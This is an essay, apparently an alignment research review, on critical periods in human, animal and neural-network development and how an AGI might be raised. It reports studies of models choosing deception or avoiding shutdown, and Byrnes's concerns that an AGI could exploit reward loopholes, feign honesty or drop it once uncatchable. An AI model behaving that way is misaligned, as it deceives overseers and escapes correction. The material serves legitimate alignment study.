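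These interviews weaken the claim that growing up together causes aversion, but they do not show that it has no effect. Someone attracted to one of seven groupmates and indifferent to the rest counted as attracted, and the researchers did not compare this attraction with attraction to outsiders. Some interviewees said they were less attracted to their groupmates than to other people. The interviewees were recalling their adolescence, some of them after half a century.

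Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel surveyed 49 people raised in kibbutzim about each of their groupmates of the opposite sex, with mixed results. Men were less attracted to women they had lived with longer, as Westermarck would predict, but women were more attracted to men they had lived with longer. Participants judged sex between a brother and sister far more wrong than sex between groupmates, although kibbutz children spent more time with their groupmates than with their siblings. Shor takes this as evidence for the power of the incest taboo. He is a party to the dispute, as a co-author of the interview study, but the figures fit Westermarck's hypothesis poorly regardless of who presents them.

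Marriages in Taiwan provide better support for a weaker version of the theory. Some families there adopted a small girl and raised her to marry their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf used records of more than 14,000 marriages to compare these couples with couples who first met at their wedding. Couples who met at the wedding had 25% more children, and couples who grew up together divorced 2.5 times as often. The younger the girl was at adoption, the fewer children the couple had. But families often treated adopted girls harshly, and neighbours looked down on such marriages, which may explain part of the difference. Couples who grew up together still had more than four children on average, which suggests that living together reduced attraction without producing disgust.

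### How people recognise siblings

In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) tested a more detailed theory on ordinary siblings. They proposed that the mind estimates how closely related each familiar person is and uses that estimate to regulate both sexual aversion and kindness. Seeing one's mother care for a newborn is a very strong sign that the baby is a sibling. A younger child never sees this for an older sibling, and so must rely on how long the two have lived together while growing up.

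Across several tests, more than 600 people answered questions about their families, how much they helped a particular sibling and how they felt about incest. Among those who had not seen their mother caring for the sibling as a newborn, those who had lived with the sibling longer helped them more and felt more disgust at the idea of sex with them. Among those who had seen this, the length of time made no difference. In 128 pairs where the participant was the older sibling, having seen the mother with the baby correlated with helping at 0.32, and at 0.22 after adjusting for time lived together. Time lived together correlated with helping at 0.24, but at only 0.04 after adjusting for having seen the mother with the baby.

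Time together in childhood also predicted helping when participants knew that the sibling was adopted or a stepsibling. Their feelings seemed to depend more on the childhood evidence of kinship than on what they believed about it. Time together did not predict generosity towards people in general, so participants who had spent more time with a sibling were not just kinder overall.

The results are correlations based on people's own reports. Siblings who have lived together longer have also had more chances to help each other and return favours, which could explain the effect. This does not easily explain why the effect disappears in people who saw the mother with the newborn, but some unmeasured feature of family life might. The kibbutz surveys are a further difficulty, because people there strongly opposed sex between siblings even though they had lived apart from their own siblings and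 had probably seen little of their mothers caring for them.

The study also counts against Shepher's idea of an imprinting window. The total time siblings had lived together predicted their feelings better than the age at which they began living together. This suggests that a human sense of kinship builds up throughout childhood, unlike a gosling's attachment, and that the resulting kindness would go to whoever the child lived with.

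### Children without parents but with each other

In these studies, companions supplement parents, but two famous case reports describe children who had little besides companions. *An Experiment in Group Upbringing* (1951), by Anna Freud and Sophie Dann, describes six German-Jewish children whose parents the Nazis had murdered. They each arrived at the Terezín concentration camp in infancy and lived together in a ward where overworked prisoners looked after them. After the war the children came to England, and at about three years old they moved to a house in Sussex, where Freud's colleagues cared for them for a year.

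At first the children hit, bit and spat at the adults and broke most of the toys. But they became upset when anyone separated them from one another, even for a few minutes, and they shared things without prompting. At meals they took more interest in whether the others had food than in their own. Over the following months they grew attached to some of the adults and learned English. Freud and Dann found them restless, aggressive and difficult, but not delinquent or mentally deficient, and thought the children's ties to one another had allowed them to develop socially.

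The children were much like the monkeys that Harlow's group raised together without mothers, which also clung to one another. But the children also showed concern for each other, at an age when most children still fight over toys, and they were hostile to nearly everyone else. Their kindness was evidently real, and their history had determined whom they were kind to.

The Czech psychologist Jarmila Koluchová described identical twin boys in *Severe Deprivation in Twins* (1972). Their mother died soon after their birth in 1960, and they spent most of their first year and a half in a children's home and then with an aunt. After that, their father and stepmother kept them apart from the rest of the family for more than five years, often in a cellar or a small unheated room, and beat them. When the authorities found them at seven, they could barely walk, spoke very little and functioned like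 three-year-olds.

Later reports followed the boys after they joined a devoted foster family. By early adolescence their IQs were average. As adults they held jobs, married and had children, and Koluchová found no serious psychological problems. They had escaped much later than any of the Romanian adoptees, so their recovery is hard to reconcile with an early deadline for all social development. It could be due to the company the twins gave each other throughout, to the exceptional care they received after their rescue, or to some ordinary care in their first 18 months, around the period that seemed to matter most for the Romanian children.

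Two case reports, one of six children and one of two, cannot establish how often companions protect deprived children. Surprising recoveries are also more likely to be published than expected failures. But the reports can show that a severe lack of parental care does not always leave a child unable to form close ties. The Romanian institutions were also full of children, but infants confined to their own cots could do little for one another.

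### Feral children

Byrnes lists feral children among the clear cases of lifelong harm, but stories of children who grew up alone or among animals are much weaker evidence than the orphanage studies. Victor of Aveyron, who came out of the woods in southern France around 1800 at the age of about 12, learned only a few words in several years of patient teaching. Observers at the time already disagreed about whether isolation had damaged him or whether he had been disabled from the start and perhaps abandoned for that reason. Nobody knew how long he had been alone, what had happened to him before that, or what he had been able to do as a toddler.

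Some of the other stories are probably false. The account of Kamala and Amala, two girls in 1920s India supposedly raised by wolves, rests mainly on the diary of the missionary who ran their orphanage, and later investigators found serious inconsistencies in it. In better-documented cases, such as that of Genie, a Californian girl whose father confined her to a room until she was 13, the children were also beaten and poorly fed, and it is unclear whether they were healthy at birth. Koluchová's twins suffered many of the same things and recovered, but they had each other and were about six years younger when help came.

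## Critical periods in artificial neural networks

Researchers who train an artificial neural network know its starting state, choose every example it learns from, and can repeat the whole process with one thing changed. In Genie's case, nobody can find out what she was like at birth or raise her again in a different home. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. It learns by adjusting its weights, the strengths of the connections between units, to reduce its errors. It has no hormones, myelin or GABA receptors. If it still has a critical period, a brain-like AGI might have one too, even if its designers never put one in.

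### Training on blurred pictures

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each picture from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After a chosen number of epochs (passes through all the training pictures), they switched to sharp pictures and trained for another 160 epochs, so every network saw as many sharp pictures as one trained without the blur.

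Networks first trained on blurred images recovered if they were given sharp ones early enough. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the networks made up to three times as many errors, and further training did not restore their accuracy.

In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different points. It did the most harm around epoch 30, when a normal network is improving fastest, and little or none once that phase was over. Timing therefore mattered even when the length of deprivation was fixed, which the studies of Romanian children could not show.

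Achille and colleagues compared their results with experiments on kittens that had one eye closed, and the curves had similar shapes. The similarity is suggestive at best, because an epoch has no natural equivalent in days and many different processes produce a curve that rises and then falls.

The kind of deficit also mattered. Networks first trained on upside-down pictures or swapped category names recovered soon after the researchers corrected the error. Visual noise did lasting harm, but less than blur. Achille and colleagues reason that blurred pictures teach the network that photographs have no fine detail, while noise teaches it nothing about photographs. Kittens raised in darkness likewise stayed open to change for longer than usual.

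The researchers also checked whether their training procedure had caused the critical period. Programmers often reduce the size of the weight changes as training goes on, which would make late learning harder. The critical period still appeared when the researchers kept the size of these changes constant. It also appeared in other types of network, with another training algorithm, and with handwritten digits instead of photographs. The blur did more damage to networks with more layers.

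### Why the window closes

Achille and colleagues explain the closure by how much the network depends on each of its weights. Suppose someone changes one weight slightly. If the network's answers change a lot, the weight matters, and if they barely change, the weight could be deleted. A quantity called Fisher information measures this sensitivity. The total for the network is

total Fisher information = average of ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²

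where p(y|x) is the probability the network gives to answer y for picture x, and ∇ is the gradient, which describes how log p changes as each weight changes. The average runs over the pictures and over the network's own answers.

This total rose steeply at first and then fell, even though accuracy kept improving slowly. The researchers interpret the fall as the network dropping connections it does not need, as a young brain does. The network was most vulnerable to blur when the total was high.

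Blur also changed which layers held the important weights. A normal network relied mostly on its middle layers, which handle medium-sized features. A network trained on blurred pictures relied on its upper layers, because there was little fine structure for the middle ones to use. If sharp pictures came early enough, the network partly reorganised. If they came after the clean-up, the important weights stayed in the upper layers and the middle layers remained underdeveloped.

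On this account, the window closes as a by-product of learning the task well, without a separate brake like those in chicks and mice. The evidence is mostly correlational, since the researchers measured Fisher information alongside vulnerability but did not change one to see whether the other followed. They suggest that the pruning of connections in animals might also be a consequence of lost adaptability rather than its cause, but they did no animal experiments.

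*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports critical periods in a much simpler system. Each layer of a linear network only multiplies and adds, so researchers can analyse its learning mathematically. The critical periods depended on the number of layers and the structure of the data, and were tied to competition between sources of information.

A simplified example shows how depth and competition can work together. Suppose a network estimates something from two noisy sources, and the signal from each source passes through two weights, first *a* and then *b*. Training changes *a* in proportion to *b*, and *b* in proportion to *a*, so if both start at 0.01, they grow very slowly at first. If an experimenter blocks the second source early on, the weights for the first source grow and remove most of the error. When the second source returns, little error is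 left to learn from. Its weights are also still about 0.01, so each changes at a hundredth of the speed it would in a single-layer network. More layers would make the delay longer still. The second source might eventually catch up, but this could take far longer than training lasts.

This resembles the competition between a kitten's eyes after an experimenter closes one. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes a closer imitation, in which two pathways each received half of a picture and the researchers blurred one half.

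### Losing the ability to learn

Even without an early deficit like the one in the blur experiments, a network can become worse at learning after a long series of good tasks. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed this in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) and published their findings in *Nature* in 2024. They trained networks on thousands of tasks in succession, built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Under standard training methods, the networks suffered a severe loss of plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks. This is different from forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it acquires new ones.

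Critical periods and loss of plasticity seem to have different causes. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) argues that critical periods in linear networks come from a competition that experimenters create by impairing one half of the network, for which the other half compensates. Loss of plasticity affects the whole network even when no part of it has been impaired. A designer who prevented one problem might therefore still face the other.

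Reinforcement learners, such as programs that learn to play video games by adjusting their behaviour to get more reward, have a related difficulty. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that such programs tend to rely too much on their earliest experiences and ignore useful evidence that comes later. The program trains on a growing store of its past experiences. At first the store is small, so the program trains on the same few events repeatedly and fits them too closely, which distorts what it learns afterwards. Dohare and colleagues suggest that loss of plasticity might contribute, because a learner's changing behaviour keeps changing the data it learns from.

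Both groups proposed resetting part of the network. Nikishin and colleagues did this periodically, which consistently improved the program's scores on a set of Atari games and on simulated movement tasks. Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation, which adds a step to ordinary training that repeatedly resets selected units to new starting values. It kept the networks able to learn throughout their image experiments, but their test on a reinforcement learner was preliminary.

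These results show that a network's loss of adaptability is at least partly reversible, but not what a reset would do to a learner's attachments or values. A game-playing program can recover from losing part of what it has learned because it can learn it again from the game. If the reset units held an agent's concern for particular people, that concern would also have to develop again, and the agent's experiences at the time would influence the result.

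### Large networks and late lessons

The size of the network makes a difference, as Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, report. They gave networks pictures with random labels for 30,000 training steps, followed by 120,000 steps mostly on the real task. They then compared the final error with that of networks that had started on the real task:

cost of a bad start = final error after random labels first − final error after the real task first

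Training first on random labels substantially harmed small networks' performance on the real task, but the harm shrank sharply as networks grew. In small networks, the harm remained even though they had mostly forgotten the random labels by the end. Small networks also reused more of the units that the random labels had occupied, whereas large ones had spare units for the real task.

This seems to conflict with Achille and colleagues' finding that swapping category names did no lasting harm. The difference may be how much the network had to unlearn. If every cat is labelled "truck", the network can still learn what cats look like and correct the name later in its last layer. Random labels for individual pictures force it to memorise each picture's label, which occupies units in the earlier layers.

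Harwani and Zheng then tested language models, the networks behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. Their models had between 100 million and one billion parameters, mostly weights. For the first half of training, some models trained on English and others on computer code, mathematics, German or Finnish. All of them then trained mostly on English, and those that had started with something else predicted English less well.

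The order of the data may not fully explain the gap. The models that started with English spent about 88% of their training steps on it, compared with 38% for the others. Harwani and Zheng report that each half of training was largely sufficient for convergence, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Their remedy, Exposure Therapy, replaced 30% of training steps with a sample of the later English text, starting from the beginning of training. This narrowed the gap in every one-billion-parameter test and improved performance on both kinds of text combined. It also raised the share of English to about 56%, so the benefit may not come entirely from better timing.

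*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of when a model sees data from the effect of how much it sees. Developers normally pretrain a language model on a vast mixture of text, then post-train it on a smaller selection to teach particular skills or behaviour. Feng and colleagues divided a fixed amount of text about music between these two stages, then trained the models on chemistry, which tends to make a model forget the music.

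Models that had seen more of the music during pretraining were worse at it immediately after post-training, but better after the later chemistry training. Dividing the music between pretraining and post-training worked best. When post-training continued until the models stopped improving, those with and without early exposure performed equally well, and the difference appeared only after the chemistry training. A test at the end of post-training would have missed it, much as happened with Harlow's young monkeys.

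### When to teach a model how to behave

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behaviour also lasts better when its teaching starts early. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on text without harmful content, and added safety material from the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. The safety material included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, and examples of refusing harmful requests. Some versions also used tags to mark unsafe text.

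The best starting point depended on the test. With ordinary text generation, models that began the safety material after 20% or 60% of pretraining complied with harmful requests least often. After further training on school mathematics, which can weaken safe behaviour, models that began at 20% stayed safest. But when the researchers used the tags to discard unsafe continuations during generation, models given the material from the beginning were safest. These models also separated safe from harmful text more clearly in their internal activity.

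Starting earlier also meant more safety material overall, but the models that saw the most were not always the safest, so timing itself seems to have had some effect. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before safety lessons can work, in which case starting as early as possible may not be best.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested something closer to character. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and added invented documents about AI systems that behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. Some models received the documents throughout training. Others received them only in midtraining, which was about the last 9% of the main training, or only in a short extra stage afterwards. The researchers then had the models choose between two actions in various scenarios, where one action was misaligned, such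 as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

| Documents added | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 29% |
| AI behaving well, throughout | 6% | 10% |
| AI behaving well, midtraining only | 4% | 22% |
| AI behaving well, extra stage only | 1% | 13% |
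| AI behaving badly, throughout | 40% | 19% |
| AI behaving badly, midtraining only | 60% | 38% |
| AI behaving badly, extra stage only | 68% | 39% |

Late documents had the largest immediate effect, but post-training removed much of it. The models trained on documents about well-behaved AI throughout changed less during post-training and finished best. However, they received about 11 times as many of these documents as the models that received them late, so their advantage could have come from either timing or quantity. The extra stage, which came last, also finished well ahead of midtraining, which doesn't fit a simple rule that earlier teaching is better. Tice and colleagues had the budget for only one training run per condition, so some of these differences may be chance.

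Models trained throughout on documents about badly behaved AI ended up better behaved than models trained without any added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early familiarity with bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that early exposure to bad examples always does lasting damage.

Many developers would prefer to add such documents late, because they could then work on an existing model. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes adding texts about compassion to an eight-billion-parameter model after its main pretraining. The paper notes that adding the texts late could make their lessons more prominent, but that spreading them throughout pretraining might have worked better. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether such lessons survive post-training.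 In some studies they lasted through later reinforcement learning, and in others the result depended on the details of training.

A lesson can also last because later training doesn't push against it. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' positions on value-laden questions during post-training. The first stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, largely set those positions. The next stage, which trains the model to produce answers people prefer, barely changed them. But the preferred and rejected answers in the commonly used training data expressed similar values. When the researchers built data in which the values clearly differed, the later stage could override the earlier one. Early values that survive ordinary training may therefore still change if later training strongly favors different ones.

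### No drives to attach

These networks have nothing that corresponds to the innate drives of a Steering Subsystem, the part of Byrnes's proposal that matters most here. A language model in pretraining learns to predict text, so when it picks the well-behaved option in Tice and colleagues' scenarios, it may only be predicting how an AI assistant would act. Tice and colleagues used single questions with two answers and did not test what a model would do over a long task. Their models' scores on general personality traits, such as narcissism, also differed much less after post-training.

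Reinforcement learners are a closer comparison because programmers give them a fixed reward function, as the genome does for humans on Byrnes's account. But the rewards in these experiments came from game scores and movement tasks, and did not depend on other agents' feelings. None of the experiments gave a network an equivalent of the wish for company or approval and then varied when it first had a companion, as Harlow did with monkeys.

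The learning rules may also differ. Achille and colleagues say they are not suggesting that their networks are a valid model of the brain. Because two such different systems both have critical periods, a third kind of learner is more likely to have one. Its strength is much harder to predict, because the effect grew with the number of layers in Achille and colleagues' experiments but shrank with the size of the network in Harwani and Zheng's.

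## Training-environment requirements for a brain-like AGI

The networks in those experiments had no innate interest in other people. A brain-like AGI with human social instincts would have that interest, so its designers would have to decide who and what it should encounter while learning. Researchers have proposed several kinds of upbringing, but they disagree about how much a good one can achieve by itself and how closely it has to resemble a human childhood.

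### Kind parents and a detached lever

People who are new to AI safety often suggest raising an AGI in a loving family. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, criticised this idea in *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The name comes from a science fiction show in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. Their captain takes a lever from its bridge back to his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. In reality, the lever would do nothing there, because the machinery it controlled would still be on the alien ship.

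Yudkowsky thinks parental love shapes children only because evolution built them to respond to it. Children often respond to kindness by becoming kind, but evolution also gave them less welcome responses, such as resentment at low status. A machine will respond to kindness in this way only if its programmers make it do so. If it wants only paperclips, it will still want only paperclips after a happy childhood. Yudkowsky accepts that what a grown AI is like will depend on how people raised it, but only in the ways its design allows.

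Byrnes's main point is hard to dispute, but his claim that unconditional niceness would be easier to program than niceness that depends on good parents is less certain. If he is right that a brain-like AGI would learn its concepts from scratch, its code could not refer directly to people or their welfare, because the AGI would not have those concepts until it had learned them. A programmer who wanted unconditional niceness would still have to connect a drive to concepts that the AGI forms during a childhood.

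Scott Viteri takes nearly the opposite position in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*. He argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the hardware, learning algorithm and architecture, because few of the possible kinds of mind work well. Accurate image-recognition networks tend to develop the same features, such as curve detectors, and he expects values to converge too, because values consist of concepts. He thinks octopuses that had invented modern AI would have fairly human values, because they would have needed factories, supply chains and a global economy, all of which require cooperation on a huge scale.

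The gap in this argument is that cooperating with useful partners does not require kindness to anyone too weak to be useful. Viteri leaves the link between large-scale cooperation and human values for a later essay. He also doubts that an AI would develop good values in time, because computers are so much faster than brains that it might be able to destroy people before it became wise. He therefore thinks alignment researchers should try to be good parents.

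In the comments, Byrnes replied that a rock raised in a loving family just sits there. When Viteri answered that he was talking about AI, Byrnes described a program that wanders around the family's house until it finds a chess set and then plays against itself for ten years. That program is an AI, but it would learn only which chess positions are good. Human children play with each other because they have a drive to play. Byrnes also doubted that a system trained only to predict what comes next would have anything like a childhood. If a mother began to ask how it was, it would finish her question. If its designers gave it a hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal, because the signal would not help it predict what it sees and hears.

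Viteri conceded that the programmer has to build in some structure, but he thinks it can be quite light. He suggested a loop in which a language model receives an observation, adjusts its weights to better predict that observation, writes a summary of its own state and chooses an action. So the disagreement is about how much structure the designer must supply. Documents about well-behaved AI changed the choices of language models that had no drives, which gives Viteri's view some support, though a model can predict what a kind agent would do without being kind itself.

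In a comment on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Byrnes explains that he puts so much weight on drives because a child's reward function is in the child's own head. Parents can influence the rewards by praising or scolding, but their words are only one input, and the child's brain determines whether praise feels good. A designer who wants an AGI to learn from praise therefore has to make praise rewarding to it.

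### Drives first, then a childhood

In 2017, David Jilk and colleagues avoided Yudkowsky's objection by proposing to identify the basic drives that make humans seek each other's company, build them into an AGI that imitates the brain, and only then raise it in a loving family. They suggested that these drives may also be essential for its intelligence to develop. In a later essay, *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, Jilk argues that no formula could capture human interests, so developers should educate and rear an AGI much like a child. One of his 2017 co-authors no longer thinks this is enough. He expects the drives to be hard to copy, and notes that humans are not reliably good outside the societies that shape them.

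In the AI Horizons Institute's *Neuro- and Developmental- Inspired AI White Paper* (2025), researchers at the University of Rochester want to add a component to generative AI that imitates the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes that helps people hold back inappropriate behaviour. They cite Harlow's monkeys and the Romanian adoptees as evidence that this architecture would not be enough without a social upbringing. A language model would act as the parent. During "wake" phases it would talk to the learner about pictures, sounds and text, and the learner would store these experiences and train on them during "sleep" phases. Once the learner could communicate, it would also learn from people.

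The argument from monkeys applies only to a learner with similar needs. Isolation harms a monkey partly because the monkey needs company, and a generative model without that need might neither suffer alone nor benefit from a parent. The AI Horizons Institute does not explain what would make a parent's approval matter to its model, though it says that children are highly motivated from the start to learn the norms of their society and that current AI systems are not. It also describes the orphans as raised in isolation, although the orphanages were full of other children, and does not mention that many isolated monkeys recovered in the company of younger ones.

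Jacob Cannell, who also takes the brain as a model for AI, has proposed raising agents in simulated worlds. Because the agents would not know they were in a simulation, designers could see how they treated each other when they believed nobody was watching, and keep the designs that produced altruistic agents. Designers could also vary one feature of the childhood at a time, which Harlow could do only crudely and nobody could do with children. The method depends on the agents never working out that they are in a simulation, and it tests their kindness towards each other, which might not extend to humans. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to be conscious whatever its designers intend. If he is right, raising thousands of agents in bad childhoods to learn which features matter could cause a great deal of suffering.

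### Childhood and the world after it

Byrnes revised his account in January 2026 to separate the childhood environment from the training environment. Programmers are used to choosing everything a reinforcement learner trains on. But a brain-like AGI would keep learning after deployment, so the real world would become part of its training environment, and nobody can choose what the real world contains. He compares this with parents who successfully shape a child's behaviour at home, but whose child finds, years later in a distant city, that different habits and beliefs suit them better.

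As a first approximation, he concludes, designers who want an AGI to stay aligned after a long time in the world should mostly ignore its childhood. The AGI will settle into whatever ways of thinking and acting suit it best, which depend on its innate drives and on the world. Keeping it in a controlled setting does not solve the problem, because careless people would still release misaligned AGIs of their own. Twin studies offer some support for this approximation, since differences between ordinary homes have little effect on adult personality.

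He then gives several reasons why the approximation is too simple. People from very different cultures and religions grow up with different ideas of a good life, and extreme deprivation does lasting harm. Given unlimited time and contact with other cultures, people might all end up with whatever suited their temperament, but an AGI may take irreversible actions long before that happens. It could also edit its own code much more easily than a person can change their brain, and so make its childhood desires permanent. Its childhood might be so unlike any human one that findings about ordinary homes would not apply.

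Which account is right depends on whether the influence of childhood fades before the AGI does something it cannot undo. Suppose, for illustration, that this influence halves with every two years of later experience, so that about 3% remains after ten years. An AGI that thought 1,000 times as fast as a person would live through ten years in under four days, but people would still respond to it at their usual pace. It could do ten years of thinking with only four days of feedback from the world, so its childhood could still supply most of what it knew about people when it made its first big decisions.

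The Romanian adoptees' lasting overfamiliarity with strangers also shows that later experience does not always correct what an early environment has done.

### Watching people and interacting with them

Byrnes thinks raising an AGI with social instincts in a loving human family would probably work. He is less convinced that it is necessary, practical or the best option, partly because he thinks people learn most of their social behaviour by watching. The anthropologist David Lancy found that adults in most societies rarely teach children directly. When they do, it is usually to control the child's behaviour rather than to pass on essential skills. Watching can also be active, since an observer can choose what to attend to, guess what will happen next and practise afterwards.

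If watching is enough, an AGI could learn from online videos, which can run much faster than real life. Byrnes thinks that we tend to imitate people we admire and adopt their values, so people could also label which characters in the videos deserve admiration, and the programmers could adjust how the AGI feels about them. Parents don't have this direct control over whom a teenager admires. Byrnes is not sure that any of this would work.

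The children Lancy describes had caregivers and playmates throughout, and may have needed them to learn from what they saw, so his evidence does not show that watching alone is sufficient. Monkeys and rats that could only watch through bars gained little from it. This counts against relying on video to train an AGI, but it does not prove that an AGI would fail, because the animals were also alone and had nobody to practise with.

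In a later post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two innate drives that he thinks are behind much human decency. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward does the same when the friend's feelings are about oneself, which makes people want others to like them and eventually take pride in being honest or helpful. A video can trigger sympathy, but it cannot provide approval because the people in it never react to the viewer. So Byrnes wants the AGI to talk to live people, who could give it a problem to solve and tell it when it has done well.

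Approval is particularly important for safety. Byrnes expects that an AGI with sympathy alone would try to maximise pleasure by any means, for example by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. He relies on Approval Reward to restrain the AGI by making it respect norms and what other people want, and he thinks Approval Reward needs live contact.

He has doubts about learning from approval too. An AGI that wants a particular person's approval may learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because the person's immediate reaction depends on how honest it seems. He would prefer its pride in honesty to grow out of an innate dislike of being confused. He would still include live people, partly because the AGI's work would be to share what it finds out with them. How much contact it would need is unclear, and each extra hour would add to the cost.

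### The cost of live contact

Byrnes estimates the speed of a brain-like AGI by comparing computer chips with nerve cells. A chip can switch every 0.5 nanoseconds, and he thinks most operations in nerve cells are accurate to about 5 milliseconds, ten million times as long. If programmers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at dividing the work into parallel parts, the AGI would still run 1,000 times as fast as a person. He warns that the real figure could be much lower or higher.

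At that speed, 20 years of experience would take about a week, and six months would take 4.4 hours. Conversation with a person can't go any faster than the person does. If contact continues around the clock and the remaining training runs at full speed, the total time is roughly

training days = (days of experience ÷ speed) + (hours of live contact ÷ (24 × number of copies))

where the copies are identical AGIs that talk to different people at the same time and then combine what they have learned. The table applies the formula to 20 years of experience at 1,000 times human speed.

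| Hours of live contact | Copies sharing it | Days of live contact | Total training days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 208 | 216 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 21 | 28 |
| 500 | 10 | 2 | 9 |

A parent who spent five hours a day with a child would reach 5,000 hours of live contact in less than three years. But in an AGI's training, those hours would take up almost all of the time, and faster chips would hardly help. Developers may also need many attempts before they get an AGI that works. Ten attempts, each giving a single copy 5,000 hours of contact, would take nearly six years, compared with about ten weeks for a team that used no live contact. Byrnes worries that teams raising their AGIs in families would lose to teams that had convinced themselves, rightly or wrongly, that this was unnecessary.

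Splitting the contact between copies reduces the delay, and Byrnes thinks that ten simultaneous conversations might teach almost as much as ten in a row, especially on different topics. This is plausible for facts but less so for attachments. If one copy of a gosling imprinted on its mother and another on a boot, nobody knows which the gosling would follow after the copies were merged. The order of experiences also matters, as experiments with networks trained on blurred pictures showed, and parallel experiences have no order.

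Speed also causes problems during conversation. If a person took two seconds to reply, an AGI running at full speed would experience a 33-minute wait. The designers could pause it between turns so that it experienced an ordinary conversation, but the conversation would take just as much calendar time.

### A responsive caregiver

The studies of children and animals suggest seven conditions that an AGI's upbringing might have to meet. The best supported is a caregiver who responds to distress. In Bucharest, having such a caregiver was linked to lower callousness in boys. A child without one lacks examples of comfort and may learn to suppress its distress.

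An AGI with human-like drives would need someone to react to what it did, even though it would not need physical care. The AI Horizons Institute gives the example of a child who goes down a slide too fast, lands hard and looks at a parent. The child is more likely to cry if the parent looks worried than if the parent smiles. A recording cannot react to what the AGI does, but a language model could, at any speed.

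An AGI raised by artificial caregivers might become attached to them instead of to humans, much as a chick can imprint on a coloured box. Byrnes worries that an AGI could misjudge whose feelings count, and either be as indifferent to humans as most people are to bacteria or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Experience with caregivers that looked and sounded human might carry over to real people, but it might also teach the AGI to expect instant answers, which no human could give. Engineers could probably replace a human caregiver's responses with artificial ones, but including some live people would be a sensible precaution until someone has tested whom such an AGI cares about.

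### Peers

The problems of monkeys raised with a mother but no playmates seem to come from missing information. A mother tolerates behavior that would make a playmate walk away or hit back, so an infant without playmates may never learn how to get along with an equal.

Peers would be the easiest companions to provide, because AGIs could play with each other at full speed. But identical copies would be poor teachers because, as Viteri points out, cooperating with a copy of yourself is easy when you know it will make the same choice as you. A group of AGIs with different drives and histories would be more instructive, but its members might become loyal mainly to each other, as the Terezín children did at first.

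Peers also have roughly equal power, which may help keep people decent. Byrnes admits that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him. If most honesty depends on imagining getting caught, an AGI powerful enough never to get caught would lose it, however well it had behaved among equals. After long deliberation, Byrnes decided that pride in one's own virtues can survive without the risk of exposure, but that this does not happen automatically. Designers could not tell from an AGI's upbringing among equals which kind of honesty it had learned. They would have to see what it did when it had power over others and no reason to expect punishment.

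### Inputs the innate detectors recognise

The experiments on chicks and on monkeys raised without seeing faces suggest that an innate detector needs the right input to trigger it. Otherwise, it may stay inactive or direct learning towards the wrong object.

This requirement comes from the detectors, which designers could choose. Byrnes thinks that human detectors respond to faces, ways of walking, the sounds of speech and soft touch, among other things. An AGI without a body would have no use for a soft-touch detector. He believes that ordinary machine learning could supply detectors for faces and speech. He also believes that an AGI's detectors should respond to people but not to animals, because people would then make sure that animals were treated well, though others may be less confident that people would do this.

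The AGI's built-in detectors would have to match its training environment. An AGI that learned mostly from video would develop sympathy by looking at images of people, but Byrnes would not want it to care about the welfare of the images themselves. It would have to learn that a recorded person once had feelings and that the recording does not. Most modern adults learn this distinction, but they also know many people in person.

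### Timing

Ducklings and artificial networks can both fail to learn from good information if it arrives too late. Whether human social development has similar deadlines is unsettled.

Designers could probably avoid most of this harm, because they would control the schedule and could save a copy of the AGI at each stage to go back to if something went wrong. They might also be able to reset part of the network to restore its ability to learn. But the AGI's speed would make a fixed deadline very hard to meet. A sensitive period lasting six months of the AGI's own time would pass in 4.4 hours at full speed, which would limit a human companion to that much ordinary conversation with it. The designers would have to slow the AGI down or make the period end after a certain amount of experience, as the sensitive period for vision in kittens seems to do.

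Designers might also want to end a critical period on purpose. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes considers whether to stop updating an AGI's desires at some point. If training matched those desires too closely to the reward signal, the AGI would want reward by any means, including loopholes its designers never intended.

Both choices have serious costs. If the updates continue, new technology will eventually create situations in which the signal no longer tracks what the designers meant. If they stop, the AGI's understanding of the world will keep changing until its old lessons no longer mean what they did. Byrnes faces a similar problem with fixed values. Locking in the belief that torture is wrong would make an AGI more predictable, but would also prevent moral progress and leave the AGI brittle when its ideas changed. He currently leans towards continued updating,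 as happens in humans, and hopes the AGI would use foresight to protect the values it cares about.

### Duration

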